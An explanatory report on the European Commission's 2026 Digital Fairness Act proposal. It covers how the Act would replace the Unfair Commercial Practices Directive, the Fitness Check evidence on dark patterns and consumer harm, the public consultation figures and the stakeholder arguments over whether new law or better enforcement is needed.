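# The Digital Fairness Act: how the EU proposal came about and how it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

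## What was proposed, and the law it would replace

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a regulation on how businesses may treat consumers. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, whose portfolio includes technology, and Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, presented it that day, according to the European Commission's *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026). The DFA would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), which since 2005 has been the EU's general law against unfair treatment of consumers by traders. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, would both have to adopt the proposal for it to become law, and they may change it first. Until a new law applies,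 the UCPD stays in force.

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would apply to high-street shops and door-to-door sellers as well as apps. Its full title refers to fair practices "in the offline and digital single market". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, called the short title a misnomer because it understates this scope. The DFA is this broad because it would take over the substance of the UCPD, which already covers selling to consumers in every medium. The Commission would then add new rules, mostly on online practices, to address gaps it found in its Fitness Check, a 2024 evaluation of three consumer laws.

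The proposal belongs to a package of three texts:

- The Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, would replace the UCPD with a regulation and add the new rules.
- The Simplification Directive, COM(2026) 1110, would amend the Consumer Rights Directive (CRD), on traders' information duties and consumers' rights to withdraw from contracts, and the ePrivacy Directive, on privacy in electronic communications.
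- The new Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation (CPC Regulation), COM(2026) 1120, would replace the 2017 rules under which national consumer authorities work together across borders, and would let the Commission pursue some EU-wide infringements itself.

### Directive and regulation

The UCPD is a directive, so each member state must pass national law to achieve the result it requires, a step known as transposition. The DFA would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

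The UCPD bans a web shop from showing the notice "only five left" beside a coat when its warehouse holds five hundred. An official in Helsinki would enforce that ban through Finland's Consumer Protection Act, which contains the Finnish version of it, and a court in Munich would apply a German statute. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Dark patterns* bases its guidance to shoppers on the Finnish Act. The Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the UCPD means, but the ban still applies to traders through 27 national texts. Under the DFA, the Helsinki official and the Munich court would apply the same article of the same EU law. The European Commission's reasons for the change include differing national interpretations and its wish to enforce some cases centrally.

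Turning a directive into national law also takes time. Member states had until 12 June 2007 to pass laws implementing the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), and those laws had to apply from 12 December 2007, more than two and a half years after the UCPD's adoption. The EU has since amended it twice. According to the European Commission, a 2019 directive on better enforcement and modernisation has applied since 28 May 2022, and a 2024 directive on the green transition, which covers environmental claims among other things, has applied since 27 September 2026. The newest changes had applied for less than seven weeks when the Commission proposed to repeal the UCPD.

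### Full harmonisation and its exceptions

The UCPD is a full harmonisation measure, which means that within its scope member states may not set weaker or stronger protection than the EU standard. An older directive on misleading advertising, from 1984, set only a minimum, so member states could protect consumers more strongly. Their laws diverged so far that the European Parliament and Council considered the differences a barrier to trade, and in 2005 the UCPD set a maximum as well. A member state cannot, for example, ban all stock notices, true and false alike, as unfair in every case, because the list of practices that are always unfair must be the same in every country. Member states still decide other matters, including the level of penalties and whether courts or administrative authorities enforce the rules.

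States may be stricter in a few areas. They may set tighter requirements for financial services and immovable property (land and buildings), since both are complex and carry serious risks for consumers. The version of the UCPD in force since September 2026 also lets them adopt rules against aggressive or misleading selling during traders' unsolicited home visits and on sales excursions organised by traders. These selling rules must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and justified on grounds of consumer protection, and the state must notify the Commission of them. The DFA would keep these exceptions, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes.

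The UCPD does not cover some other matters, so its limit on stricter national rules does not apply to them. Contract law still governs whether a contract is valid, and other laws cover product health and safety, taste and decency, and practices that harm only a trader's competitors. Where another EU law regulates a specific aspect of an unfair practice, that law takes precedence on that aspect.

The directive still covers a broad range of conduct. A commercial practice is any act, omission or communication by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A consumer is a natural person acting outside their trade or profession, and "product" includes services and digital content. The rules apply before, during and after a sale, so they cover advertisements, checkout pages and the handling of cancellations. They also cover dark patterns, which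 are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make, although the directive's definitions do not include the term. The Commission took that position in its non-binding 2021 guidance, quoted in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025).

### The consumer and the decision

Most of the UCPD's tests depend on how a practice affects, or is likely to affect, a consumer's decision. The usual benchmark is the average consumer, a hypothetical person whom the UCPD describes as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts also allow for differences in language, culture and society that affect how such a person would understand a practice. Courts use their own judgement, guided by the case law of the Court of Justice, to work out how this consumer would typically react. They do not need a survey showing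 that most shoppers believed a notice, because the European Parliament and Council stated that the test is not statistical. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, such as children, the benchmark becomes the average member of that group.

A separate rule protects vulnerable consumers, whether or not the trader meant to reach them. It applies where a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity makes its members particularly susceptible, and where the trader could have foreseen this. A court then judges the practice from the viewpoint of the average member of that group. A notice that most adults would ignore can thus be unfair because of its foreseeable effect on, say, elderly readers. The same provision allows ordinary advertising exaggeration that nobody is supposed to take literally.

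The decision at stake is a transactional decision, which EU law defines as a consumer's decision on whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a contractual right. Deciding not to act also counts, so someone who stays in a subscription because the cancellation page misled them has taken a transactional decision.

### The tests, applied to "only five left"

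The UCPD puts its general ban before its list of specific bans, which is in an annex at the end. It is easier to judge a practice by checking the list first, because a practice on the list is banned without any inquiry into consumers' behaviour.

The coat notice is a good test case because such notices are common. The Fitness Check found that 66% of consumers had seen claims that a product was low in stock or in high demand, according to the law firm Freshfields. That figure covers both true and false claims.

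#### The blacklist

Annex I, known as the blacklist, lists the practices that are unfair in all circumstances. In 2005 it had 31 entries, 23 on misleading practices and eight on aggressive ones. They include falsely claiming to be about to close down and directly urging children to buy an advertised product. Later amendments added more entries, such as the 2019 directive's entry on reselling event tickets that a trader had bought with automated software. Parltrack, a database of EU legislative files, summarises this and other additions.

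A bare "only five left" is hard to place on the blacklist. Point 7 bans falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time in order to force an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time to make an informed choice. The coat notice is false and pushes people to hurry, but it concerns quantity, not time. One could argue that shoppers take few coats to mean little time. But the blacklist is exhaustive, and only practices that match an entry are banned without a case-by-case test, which weighs against a loose reading. Point 18 covers materially inaccurate information about market conditions or the possibility of finding the product, but only if the trader means to sell on terms worse than normal market conditions, and the shop may be charging an ordinary price.

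Point 7 would fit well if the shop put a countdown clock beside the notice and the clock restarted when it reached zero. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority describes such fake timers as always unfair, but its guidance applies a case-by-case test to false information about availability. On the facts given, it is therefore safer to go on to the next test.

#### Misleading actions and omissions

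A practice is a misleading action under Article 6 if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even if every fact in it is correct. The deception must concern one of the matters the article lists, such as the price, the trader's identity, the consumer's rights or the main characteristics of the product. It must also cause, or be likely to cause, the average consumer to take a transactional decision they would not have taken otherwise.

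The coat notice meets each condition, so it is a misleading action and therefore unfair. The number is false, and Article 6 lists availability among a product's main characteristics. A shopper who believes the coats are nearly gone is likely to buy at once, without comparing prices or thinking it over. The average consumer, however observant, cannot check the real stock from a product page.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a similar view of such notices under British rules derived from the UCPD. *Urgency and price reduction claims* (CMA, 2023) uses "Only 5 left" as its example of a scarcity claim, and the CMA treated notices with untrue stock levels as misleading in the examples it sent to online businesses. The CMA's view does not bind anyone in the EU, but its reasoning also applies under the UCPD.

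Article 7 covers misleading omissions. A trader infringes it by leaving out, hiding or obscuring material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if doing so is likely to change that decision. Limits of space or time in the medium count in the trader's favour. Suppose the shop really has five coats today but expects five hundred more tomorrow morning. The number is now true, but the shop has not mentioned the delivery that makes it unimportant. An authority could treat this as an omission, or as a misleading action because of the overall presentation.

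#### Aggressive practices

Under Articles 8 and 9, a practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and so leads or is likely to lead the consumer to make a decision they would not have made otherwise. Relevant factors include timing and persistence, threatening language, and burdensome obstacles to ending a contract.

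The coat notice probably does not count as undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over the consumer. The notice applies some pressure, but a shop selling a coat to a casual visitor hardly has that kind of power. The case would be stronger against an airline that showed a false "only five seats left" notice to passengers it knew were stranded after a cancelled flight. Article 9 specifically mentions traders knowingly exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

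#### The general clause

Article 5(2) contains the general clause, a broad ban that covers unfair practices the other provisions miss. It prohibits a practice that meets both of two conditions. First, the practice must be contrary to professional diligence, which is the skill and care reasonably expected of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith in the trader's field. Second, it must materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, or be likely to do so. Material distortion means appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and thereby causing them to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

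The false notice would also breach the general clause, because inventing a stock figure is not honest market practice and the effect on the shopper is the same. But an authority that had already found a misleading action would not need the general clause, since Article 6 does not require separate proof that the trader fell short of professional diligence.

The general clause matters more when the notice is true. If the shop has five coats and no more on order, and says so in a pop-up on every page, nothing is false or hidden, and a court may doubt that the pop-ups amount to harassment. It would then have to decide whether a diligent trader would behave like this and whether the repetition appreciably impairs an informed choice, and judges could reasonably disagree. The Commission asked about this kind of case in its 2025 consultation on the DFA. According to Osborne Clarke, the consultation's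 list of possible dark patterns included pressure through scarcity claims even when stock really is limited.

#### Proof and consequences

Where appropriate, national courts and authorities can require the shop to support its claim about stock with evidence, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if that evidence is missing or insufficient. They can also order the shop to take the notice down without proof that any shopper lost money or that the shop acted intentionally or negligently. Depending on the country, a competitor or a consumer organisation with a legitimate interest may bring the case before a court, an administrative authority or either. National law sets the penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

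## What the review of consumer law examined and found

The Digital Fairness Act grew out of the New Consumer Agenda, the consumer policy strategy that the Commission presented on 13 November 2020. In it, the Commission promised to analyse whether the EU needed more legislation or other action to make trade as fair for consumers online as offline. It launched that analysis, the Fitness Check, in May 2022, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check of EU consumer law* (2024). The Commission published the full 218-page report on 3 October 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Addictive models and targeted advertising, European consumers are not yet sufficiently protected* (2024).

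"Fitness check" is the Commission's term for an evaluation of how well a group of EU laws has met its objectives. It makes no proposals. According to AK Europa, which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, the Commission had last done a fitness check of consumer and marketing law in 2017. The new one covered 2017 to 2023.

The review examined three directives that apply to most traders and most consumer markets: the UCPD, the CRD and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, which frees consumers from unfair standard terms in their contracts. Together they govern most of an online purchase. When a shopper buys the coat from the previous section, the UCPD applies to the stock notice, the CRD to the information at the checkout and the right to return the coat, and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive to the seller's standard terms.

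### How the Commission gathered its evidence

According to the timeline in *Fitness Check of EU Consumer Law on Digital Fairness*, the Commission invited comments on its plans from 17 May to 14 June 2022 and ran a public consultation from 28 November 2022 to 20 February 2023. It also commissioned an external study, which came out in two parts with annexes the day after the report. Consumers answered a survey about their experiences online, and organisations received a separate questionnaire. The response of IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, shows that organisations were promised in the questionnaire that all data on costs would be kept confidential and anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the cost figures against individual companies' answers.

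The Commission closely examined practices including dark patterns, addictive design, personalised advertising and pricing, influencer marketing, subscriptions, AI chatbots and ticket sales. According to the law firm Wiggin (2024), it chose them partly because stakeholders mentioned them often and partly because evidence about them was available. This was a sensible way to find problems, but it means the case studies cover practices people complain about rather than a cross-section of online trade.

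Two earlier exercises had counted dark patterns directly on websites. The *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment*, which the Commission published in 2022, included a mystery shopping exercise, in which researchers visit sites as ordinary customers would and record what they meet. They found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. The commonest kinds were:

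- hidden information, or a "false hierarchy" that makes one option more prominent than another
- options ticked in advance
- nagging, meaning repeated requests to do the same thing
- difficult cancellation
- forced registration

Countdown timers and limited-time messages were fairly common on shopping platforms, while nagging was more typical of health and fitness sites. The researchers found broadly similar levels of dark patterns on apps and websites, across member states, and among EU and non-EU traders, and smaller traders used them too.

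The second exercise was a "sweep", a coordinated check of websites by national consumer authorities. Authorities from 23 member states, Norway and Iceland screened 399 online shops that sold goods ranging from textiles to electronics. They looked for fake countdown timers, designs that steer shoppers towards a choice, and hidden information. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) reports that 148 shops, or 37%, had at least one of these. Fake timers appeared on 42 sites, steering on 54 and hidden information on 70, and some shops used more than one. The authorities also checked the apps of 102 of the shops and found at least one of the three practices on 27.

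The gap between 97% and 37% comes largely from what each team counted. The mystery shoppers visited the most popular services of all kinds and recorded a wider range of designs, including nagging and forced registration, while the authorities checked only retailers, for three patterns. The authorities' sweep is the better guide to ordinary online shops. Its count of fake timers is the closest of these figures to a count of infringements, since the UCPD already bans such timers. The 97% figure is a poor measure of illegality, because a single preselected box was enough to put a site in the total and, as the researchers noted, dark patterns often fall in a blurred area between legitimate persuasion and illegitimate manipulation.

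### How common consumers said the problems were

The consumer survey for the Fitness Check asked people what they had encountered online. The Commission published some of the results in a question-and-answer document, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced. Freshfields' *Digital Fairness Fitness Check Part 1* (2024) cites other results from the report itself.

| What consumers reported | Share |
|---|---|
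| Claims that a product was available only for a limited time | 61% |
| Repeated requests to make the same decision | 48% |
| Messages that questioned a decision they had already made | 42% |
| A site or app design that made it very difficult to cancel a subscription | 40% |
| Preselected options that favoured the company and were hard to change | 37% |
| An impression that a company knew their vulnerabilities and used them commercially | 37% |
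| A price that rose during the purchase | 32% |
| Spending more time or money than intended because of features such as autoplay or rewards | 31% |
| Free trials that often turned automatically into paid subscriptions | 29% |

These survey answers are better evidence for some problems than for others. People know if they struggled to cancel a subscription, but they usually cannot tell whether the deadline on a limited-time offer was real. They have even more difficulty judging whether a company used their vulnerabilities, so the 37% measures suspicion rather than actual targeting. Surveys can also miss harm, because consumers cannot report information that a site hid from them.

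The public consultation produced higher figures. Of the consumers who took part, 89% said dark patterns had confused them and 76% said they had felt pressured to buy by a site's language or design. Anyone could respond, and people with a grievance have more reason to, so neither figure describes consumers in general.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an independent body within the Commission that checks the quality of its evaluations, had doubts about the evidence as a whole. According to Freshfields, the Board observed that the quantitative analysis rested mainly on opinions and advised the Commission not to suggest that its evidence was robust. According to Wiggin, the Board also said that weak monitoring since 2017 made it hard to compare traders' compliance over time. The Commission accepted part of this criticism and asked readers to bear in mind the limits and uncertainties of the evidence,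 but it defended its main conclusions as consistent with earlier evaluations.

A later survey, conducted by Ipsos for the Commission in 2024, allows a more direct comparison of online and offline shopping. It questioned 25,653 people. In the 2025 Consumer Conditions Scoreboard, its regular report on consumers' experiences, the Commission found that online shoppers were over 60% more likely than offline shoppers to have problems with their purchases. The Commission's summary, *Key consumer data*, also gives the share who had encountered fake reviews (66%) and misleading discounts (61%). The comparison supports the concern behind the New Consumer Agenda, but it cannot show that the law is to blame, because online purchases also carry a risk of late or damaged delivery that does not depend on unfair conduct and does not arise when customers take goods home from a shop.

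### The €7.9 billion estimate and the cost to business

The Commission estimated that problems in the digital environment cost EU consumers €7.9 billion a year and that younger people lost the most. That is about €18 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants.

Estimates of consumer detriment, the term for losses of this kind, usually start from a survey. Researchers measure how many people had a problem and how much the average problem cost, and then scale the result up to the whole population:

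total loss = number of consumers × share with a problem × average loss

The European Commission developed an earlier method and used it to inform its previous fitness check. The method measured financial losses both before and after redress (refunds and other compensation) and estimated lost time and psychological harm. The researchers tested their survey results against complaints data and a check of sellers' websites.

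The Scrutiny Board objected to the second term of the formula behind the €7.9 billion estimate. According to Wiggin, the estimate relied primarily on opinion data and treated the problems people perceived as equivalent to the rate of complaints. Any error in that term changes the total by the same proportion. If a quarter of the reported problems were misunderstandings and the average loss stayed the same, the total would fall to about €5.9 billion.

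In its *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*, which opened preparations for the DFA in July 2025, the European Commission wrote that the €7.9 billion estimate probably understated the problem because it left out lost time and non-financial harm, such as harm to mental health. For example, a parent who spends an evening cancelling a game subscription before the next payment is due would add nothing to the estimate.

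The estimate therefore supports the view that the harm runs to billions of euros, but it is too imprecise to be treated as a guaranteed minimum. The Commission nevertheless told the press that the figure was "at least" €7.9 billion. The press release also attributed the whole sum to harmful commercial practices, whereas the executive summary used the looser phrase "problems experienced in the digital environment". The difference matters because a law on unfair practices might not prevent losses that have other causes.

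The Commission estimated that complying with the three directives costs businesses across the EU between €511 million and €737.3 million a year. Depending on the compliance activity, 10% to 18% of traders reported high costs, while most reported low costs or none. The directives impose no reporting obligations, which helps explain the low costs. The Scrutiny Board considered the costs hard to quantify because digital businesses vary so much in size and type, and the Commission qualified its conclusion with the words "to the extent that the costs can be quantified and attributed".

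In its press release, the Commission noted that traders pay much less to comply with the directives (€737 million) than consumers lose even with them in force (€7.9 billion). The comparison suggests that the existing rules are not a heavy burden, but it does not justify new ones. That would require estimates of the losses a new law would prevent and the costs it would add, which an evaluation of past law does not produce.

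### The verdict and its causes

The Commission judged the directives against the five criteria it uses for all such evaluations. It gave them a weak rating only for effectiveness.

| Criterion | What it tests | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whether the laws achieved their objectives | Limited | High levels of complaints and harm, legal uncertainty, insufficient enforcement |
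| Efficiency | Whether costs were proportionate to benefits | Positive with limitations | Compliance costs generally not high, some room to simplify |
| Coherence | Whether the laws fit together and with other laws | Positive with limitations | Consistent with each other, but authorities must read them alongside newer digital laws |
| Relevance | Whether the objectives still match needs | Positive with limitations | Objectives still valid, but technology is changing faster |
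| EU added value | Whether the EU achieved more than states could alone | Positive | Moderately or significantly better results than national action |

The Commission considered the directives still relevant and necessary, but found that in the digital environment they had "only partially achieved" their two objectives, a high level of consumer protection and a better-functioning internal market. In its view, the imbalance of power between traders and consumers persists online, where traders can reach more people faster and with more persuasive techniques. Consumers also pay less attention online and are less likely to read terms carefully.

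The review named four main causes, the first of which was weak enforcement. Consumers had gained new rights to sue collectively, and national authorities were cooperating better across borders, yet too few cases reached the courts. Anyone who wanted to test how the directives applied to a digital practice had to take considerable risks and meet a difficult burden of proof. A separate Commission report from 2024 described the same problem with the 2019 directive on better enforcement and modernisation. The Commission counted few formal enforcement decisions under that directive and no Court of Justice judgments, though one case on price reductions was pending.

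The second cause was legal uncertainty. The directives state broad principles, which has helped them remain applicable as technology changes, but the Commission found that traders could not translate those principles into decisions about interfaces and software. For example, in its non-binding 2021 guidance, the Commission interpreted "transactional decision" to include a decision to go on using a service, so a feed designed to keep people scrolling could fall under the UCPD. Wiggin noted that the directive does not state this expressly and that national rulings have diverged.

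National rules diverged partly because of that uncertainty. Some member states had passed or were considering laws on influencers and subscriptions, and Germany and France had introduced a cancellation button for online contracts. A company selling subscriptions across the EU might need a different cancellation page in each country. This fragmentation, which the Commission described as a growing risk, later became one of the arguments for a regulation.

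The fourth cause was poor incentives. The Commission concluded that the market did not reward "digital fairness by design". A trader who designs a fair checkout may lose sales to a competitor who does not, and cannot be sure that the design complies with the law.

### New law or better enforcement

The findings support two different remedies. One is enforcement. Fake countdown timers are already blacklisted, yet the authorities found them on more than a tenth of the shops they screened. Another ban would do little for consumers if authorities did not enforce the existing one. When the Commission announced the results of the sweep in 2023, Didier Reynders, then the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, pointed out that binding tools already existed and called on national authorities to use them.

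The Commission found that EU consumer law applied to digital subscriptions but contained no express rules on automatic renewals, reminders or the conversion of free trials into paid contracts. This gap supports the case for legislation, because an authority cannot readily fine a company for failing to send a reminder that no law requires. The Commission saw similar gaps for addictive design and for virtual items and currencies in video games, including loot boxes, which players buy without knowing what they contain.

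Most dark patterns fall somewhere between these two examples. Many may already be unlawful under the UCPD's general tests, as the Commission acknowledged, but the blacklist covers only a few, and none of its entries refers specifically to digital interfaces. Authorities have hardly used the rules on aggressive practices against dark patterns. More cases would make the law clearer, but few people bring them, partly because the law is unclear. A specific ban could lead to more cases by removing the need to prove an effect on the average consumer. It would still need interpretation at first, and it would not solve staff shortages at the authorities that enforce it.

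Business groups read the report as a case for enforcement. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, argued in *Consumer Protection* (2024), published the next day, that stronger cooperation between national authorities would bring faster results than new rules. It cited the Scrutiny Board and objected to the timing of the evaluation, which took place while the EU was still adopting, or had only begun to apply, the Digital Services Act (DSA), on online platforms, and the AI Act. EuroCommerce (2024), which represents retailers, urged the Commission and member states to step up enforcement. A year later DIGITALEUROPE (2025), another technology association, still attributed the problem to uneven enforcement, not a lack of rules.

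The objection about timing has some merit, because nobody could yet measure the newer laws' effects. The Commission replied that those laws address particular types of trader or technology and were never meant to cover every problematic practice. More experience with the DSA would show how well it restrains large platforms, but little about the practices of a clothing shop that sells through its own website.

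Kühling and Sauerborn (2024) wrote *Digital Fairness in Online Retail* for three retail associations. According to the associations' summary in EuroCommerce's *Study on Digital Fairness* (2024), they concluded that the legal framework was mostly fit for dealing with dark patterns and needed only stronger enforcement and small adjustments. The associations presented the study in November 2024, but its final version is dated 5 September, four weeks before the Commission published the Fitness Check. It therefore makes a separate legal argument about the same question and cannot count as a rebuttal of the Fitness Check's findings.

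BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, welcomed the report in *European Commission reveals blind spots in protecting consumers online* (2024) as confirmation of shortcomings it had long criticised. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), it answered the argument about newer laws by saying that their scope is limited, which leaves the UCPD as a safety net for everything else. Anna Cavazzini, the Green MEP who chaired the Parliament's consumer protection committee (IMCO), wanted to go further. She called for a cancellation button and for a reversal of the burden of proof, so that consumers would no longer have to prove manipulation. But according to *MEPs Scrutinise Commission on Digital Fairness Fitness Check*, the five committee members who asked questions at a meeting with the Commission in November 2024 showed no strong desire for ambitious new rules.

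### What the report said about a future law

The Commission listed five areas for improvement: the most harmful practices, legal uncertainty and fragmentation, consistency with other EU laws, enforcement, and simplification. It made no recommendation on the format or content of future action. All five areas could lead to legislation, and several could also lead to measures short of legislation.

The discussion of dark patterns was more specific. Freshfields read it as suggesting that the EU could add practices to the UCPD's blacklist, such as pressure through scarcity claims, shaming language and charges that appear just before payment. Amending the existing directive would have been enough to add all of these. The Commission also mentioned measures that need no legislation, including updated guidance, checklists for authorities, automated enforcement tools and a European database of dark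 patterns.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, instructed Michael McGrath to develop a Digital Fairness Act in a mission letter that was public before the Fitness Check report. The letter, which the press release of 3 October 2024 quoted, listed dark patterns, influencer marketing, addictive design and online profiling that exploits vulnerabilities as targets. The Commission's call for evidence in July 2025 nevertheless presented the instruction as following from the results of the Fitness Check. The legal form was still open at that point, with the likely type of initiative given as "Directive or Regulation".

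## How the findings became a proposal, 2024 to 2026

Only the Commission can propose most EU laws, so Parliament and the member states' governments have to ask it for the laws they want. Before the Commission published its Fitness Check in October 2024, both had asked it to act on parts of what became the Digital Fairness Act.

### The political mandate

In a resolution of 12 December 2023, Parliament called on the Commission to propose legislation against addictive design, meaning features such as autoplay and endless scrolling that keep people on a service longer than they intended. It also wanted the Commission to close gaps in the law on dark patterns. The Council followed on 14 May 2024 with conclusions on influencers. Maria Niestadt of Parliament's research service says they invited the Commission and the member states to develop policies that encourage responsible behaviour by influencers,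 and to take influencers' effect on minors into account. Neither text bound the Commission, and it could have met the Council's request with guidance or training instead of a law.

Von der Leyen turned these requests into an instruction in her mission letter to McGrath of 17 September 2024, sixteen days before the Fitness Check came out. She added exploitative online profiling to the subjects that Parliament and the Council had raised. Critics can fairly object that she promised a law before the Commission published the evidence for one. But Commission staff had been working on the evaluation since 2022, and her office may have known what they would conclude.

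Parliament returned to the subject in two resolutions in 2025, one on commercial practices in the internal market (8 May) and one on the protection of minors online (26 November). The European Commission cites both, along with the 2023 resolution, as calls for a law that would also deal with loot boxes and in-app currencies, neither of which was on von der Leyen's list. The Council moved closer to Parliament's position on 26 February 2026, when it recognised "the need to address existing regulatory gaps" in its conclusions on the Commission's consumer strategy up to 2030.

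### How the date and the scope changed

The Commission at first expected to move faster than it did. *Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing by the consultancy Publyon, gave spring 2025 for a twelve-week public consultation and early 2026 as the earliest date for a proposal. The regulatory news service MLex ran the headline *EU Digital Fairness Act set for early 2026*. The consultation did not open until 17 July 2025, and the Commission's work programme for 2026 scheduled the proposal for the fourth quarter. In November 2025 the law firm Goodwin (2025) still thought the third quarter possible and suggested that the law could enter into force by late 2027. By 21 October 2026 the technology association CCIA was giving 11 November as the publication date, and the Commission published the proposal that day.

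During these months, besides the public consultation, the Commission surveyed children through an EU participation platform and held dialogues, some with young people and some on how online consumer protection works in practice, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal*. According to *Commission Publishes DFA Consultation Summary Report*, an item in a newsletter on the DFA, it also sent stakeholders two detailed questionnaires on how the current rules fall short, to prepare for the impact assessment.

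The DFA's scope was still undecided in 2025. MLex reported that the Commission might add dynamic pricing, in which prices move with demand, depending on the evidence it gathered that year. The Commission did add it, and now names "obscure dynamic pricing" among the problems the DFA would tackle. According to *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation*, Pablo Arias Echeverría, an MEP from the centre-right EPP, asked whether the law could help against cheap and unsafe goods from platforms outside the EU, notably Chinese ones. The Commission acknowledged the problem, and its July 2025 call for evidence listed unfair competition from non-EU traders among the effects of unclear rules.

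On 26 January 2026 Parliament's consumer protection committee, IMCO, held a first hearing on what the law should cover. Szczepanski (2026) reported on the news site Electron Libre that the Commission was exploring large-scale age verification, possibly through the EU's digital identity wallet, and tighter rules on addictive design and on advertising aimed at minors. She saw a paradox in the Commission promising to simplify the rules for business while considering measures that would change how digital services are built.

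Age verification was dropped from the DFA. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal leaves it to the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety online. The DFA's rules on advertising and pricing would not require traders to process extra personal data to find out whether a customer is a minor. A trader would breach them only if it knew with "reasonable certainty" that the customer was a minor. Web shops would therefore not have to check every customer's age, but the protection of minors under the DFA would depend heavily on the KIDS Act, which Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt.

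### The public consultation

The consultation ran for 14 weeks, from 17 July to 24 October 2025, and drew 3,341 responses. A separate call for evidence, which invited free-form comments, drew 4,325. According to the European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), 1,594 of the questionnaire responses appeared to be part of one organised campaign by consumers. The Commission analysed these separately and removed 14 invalid or duplicate entries, leaving 1,733 responses for the main results. Of these, 1,289 came from consumers, 144 from business associations and 85 from large companies.

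Respondents could choose more than one kind of action for each topic, so the figures in a row can add up to more than 100%.

| Topic | New binding rules | Better enforcement | No action needed | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patterns | 72% | 31% | 6% | 3% |
| Addictive design | 70% | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| Features of digital products such as video games | 70% | 25% | 4% | 11% |
| Unfair personalisation | 70% | 27% | 8% | 5% |
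| Influencer marketing | 68% | 29% | 6% | 7% |
| Marketing related to prices | 25% | 22% | 7% | 54% |
| Digital contracts | 27% | 23% | 7% | 52% |
| Other, more general measures | 24% | 22% | 8% | 52% |

Support for rules on prices and contracts was low mostly because of respondents who gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, 53% wanted binding rules on price marketing and 56% wanted them on digital contracts. These were smaller majorities than the 73% to 79% for the first five topics.

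All 1,594 campaign responses supported binding rules on the first five topics and expressed no opinion on the rest. The Commission excluded them from the main results. Including them would have raised support for rules on dark patterns from 72% to 85%. The remaining responses show a weaker version of the same pattern, with few people undecided on the first five topics and more than half undecided on the others. This may be because the main results still include some people who followed the campaign's advice loosely. Respondents may also have tired of a long questionnaire, or found contract law harder to judge than autoplay.

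#### The 58% who wanted an opt-in

The Commission asked the 1,509 respondents who favoured EU action on addictive design which measures they supported. The most popular, at 78%, was to switch addictive features off by default for minors, while 58% wanted them off by default for all consumers, who could then opt in. Some 53% wanted consumers to have more control over the features, and 31% wanted to prohibit certain features for minors.

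The 58% excludes respondents who saw no need for EU action. The 877 respondents who supported the measure make up 51% of all 1,733, which is still a large share for a measure that would change how most social media apps work when first opened. Few of these supporters were businesses. Among large companies that accepted some EU action, support for the various measures on addictive design ranged from 15% to 32%, and among business associations from 12% to 18%.

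#### What the sample can show

Anyone could take part, and the Commission warned that the responses do not represent the views of the EU population. About 4% of the EU's inhabitants live in the Netherlands, compared with 38% of the consumers in the main results, which exclude the campaign responses that were also mostly Dutch. The results therefore do not show that seven in ten Europeans want a law against dark patterns.

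It is more useful for finding out what organised interests and motivated individuals want, and where they disagree. For example, among businesses that favoured action on dark patterns, support for tackling each listed practice ranged from 32% to 73% for small and medium-sized firms, but only from 14% to 22% for large companies. Only 41 small firms and 50 large ones answered, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on any claim to speak for business as a whole. Smaller firms may believe that dark patterns benefit their bigger competitors.

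In response to the open questions, many consumers also said they wanted video games they had paid for to remain accessible after the publisher ended support, an issue the Commission had not put at the centre of its questionnaire. The number of such comments cannot establish how many people care about the issue, but the comments can alert officials to a problem they had overlooked.

### The dispute over whether to legislate

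Consumer organisations and technology companies had been arguing about whether a new law was needed since the Fitness Check. In March 2026, with the proposal eight months away, both sides published their demands within a week of each other.

In a joint industry letter published on 16 March, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) and the other signatories objected that the case for the DFA relied heavily on an out-of-date evaluation. They repeated CCIA's objection about timing and added that the Fitness Check had left out several revisions of consumer law. They also argued that the Commission's plan for another digital law contradicted its promises to make Europe more competitive. Meta (2026) had gone further in a submission registered on 11 March, asking the Commission to halt all new digital legislation, including the DFA, until it had reviewed and reformed the existing laws.

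BEUC set out its own demands on 18 March. It wanted the EU to stop misleading and addictive design and to deal with in-app purchases. Its most far-reaching request concerned the foundations of EU consumer law. BEUC argued that central parts of this law are more than 20 years old and that the concept of the average consumer needs updating.

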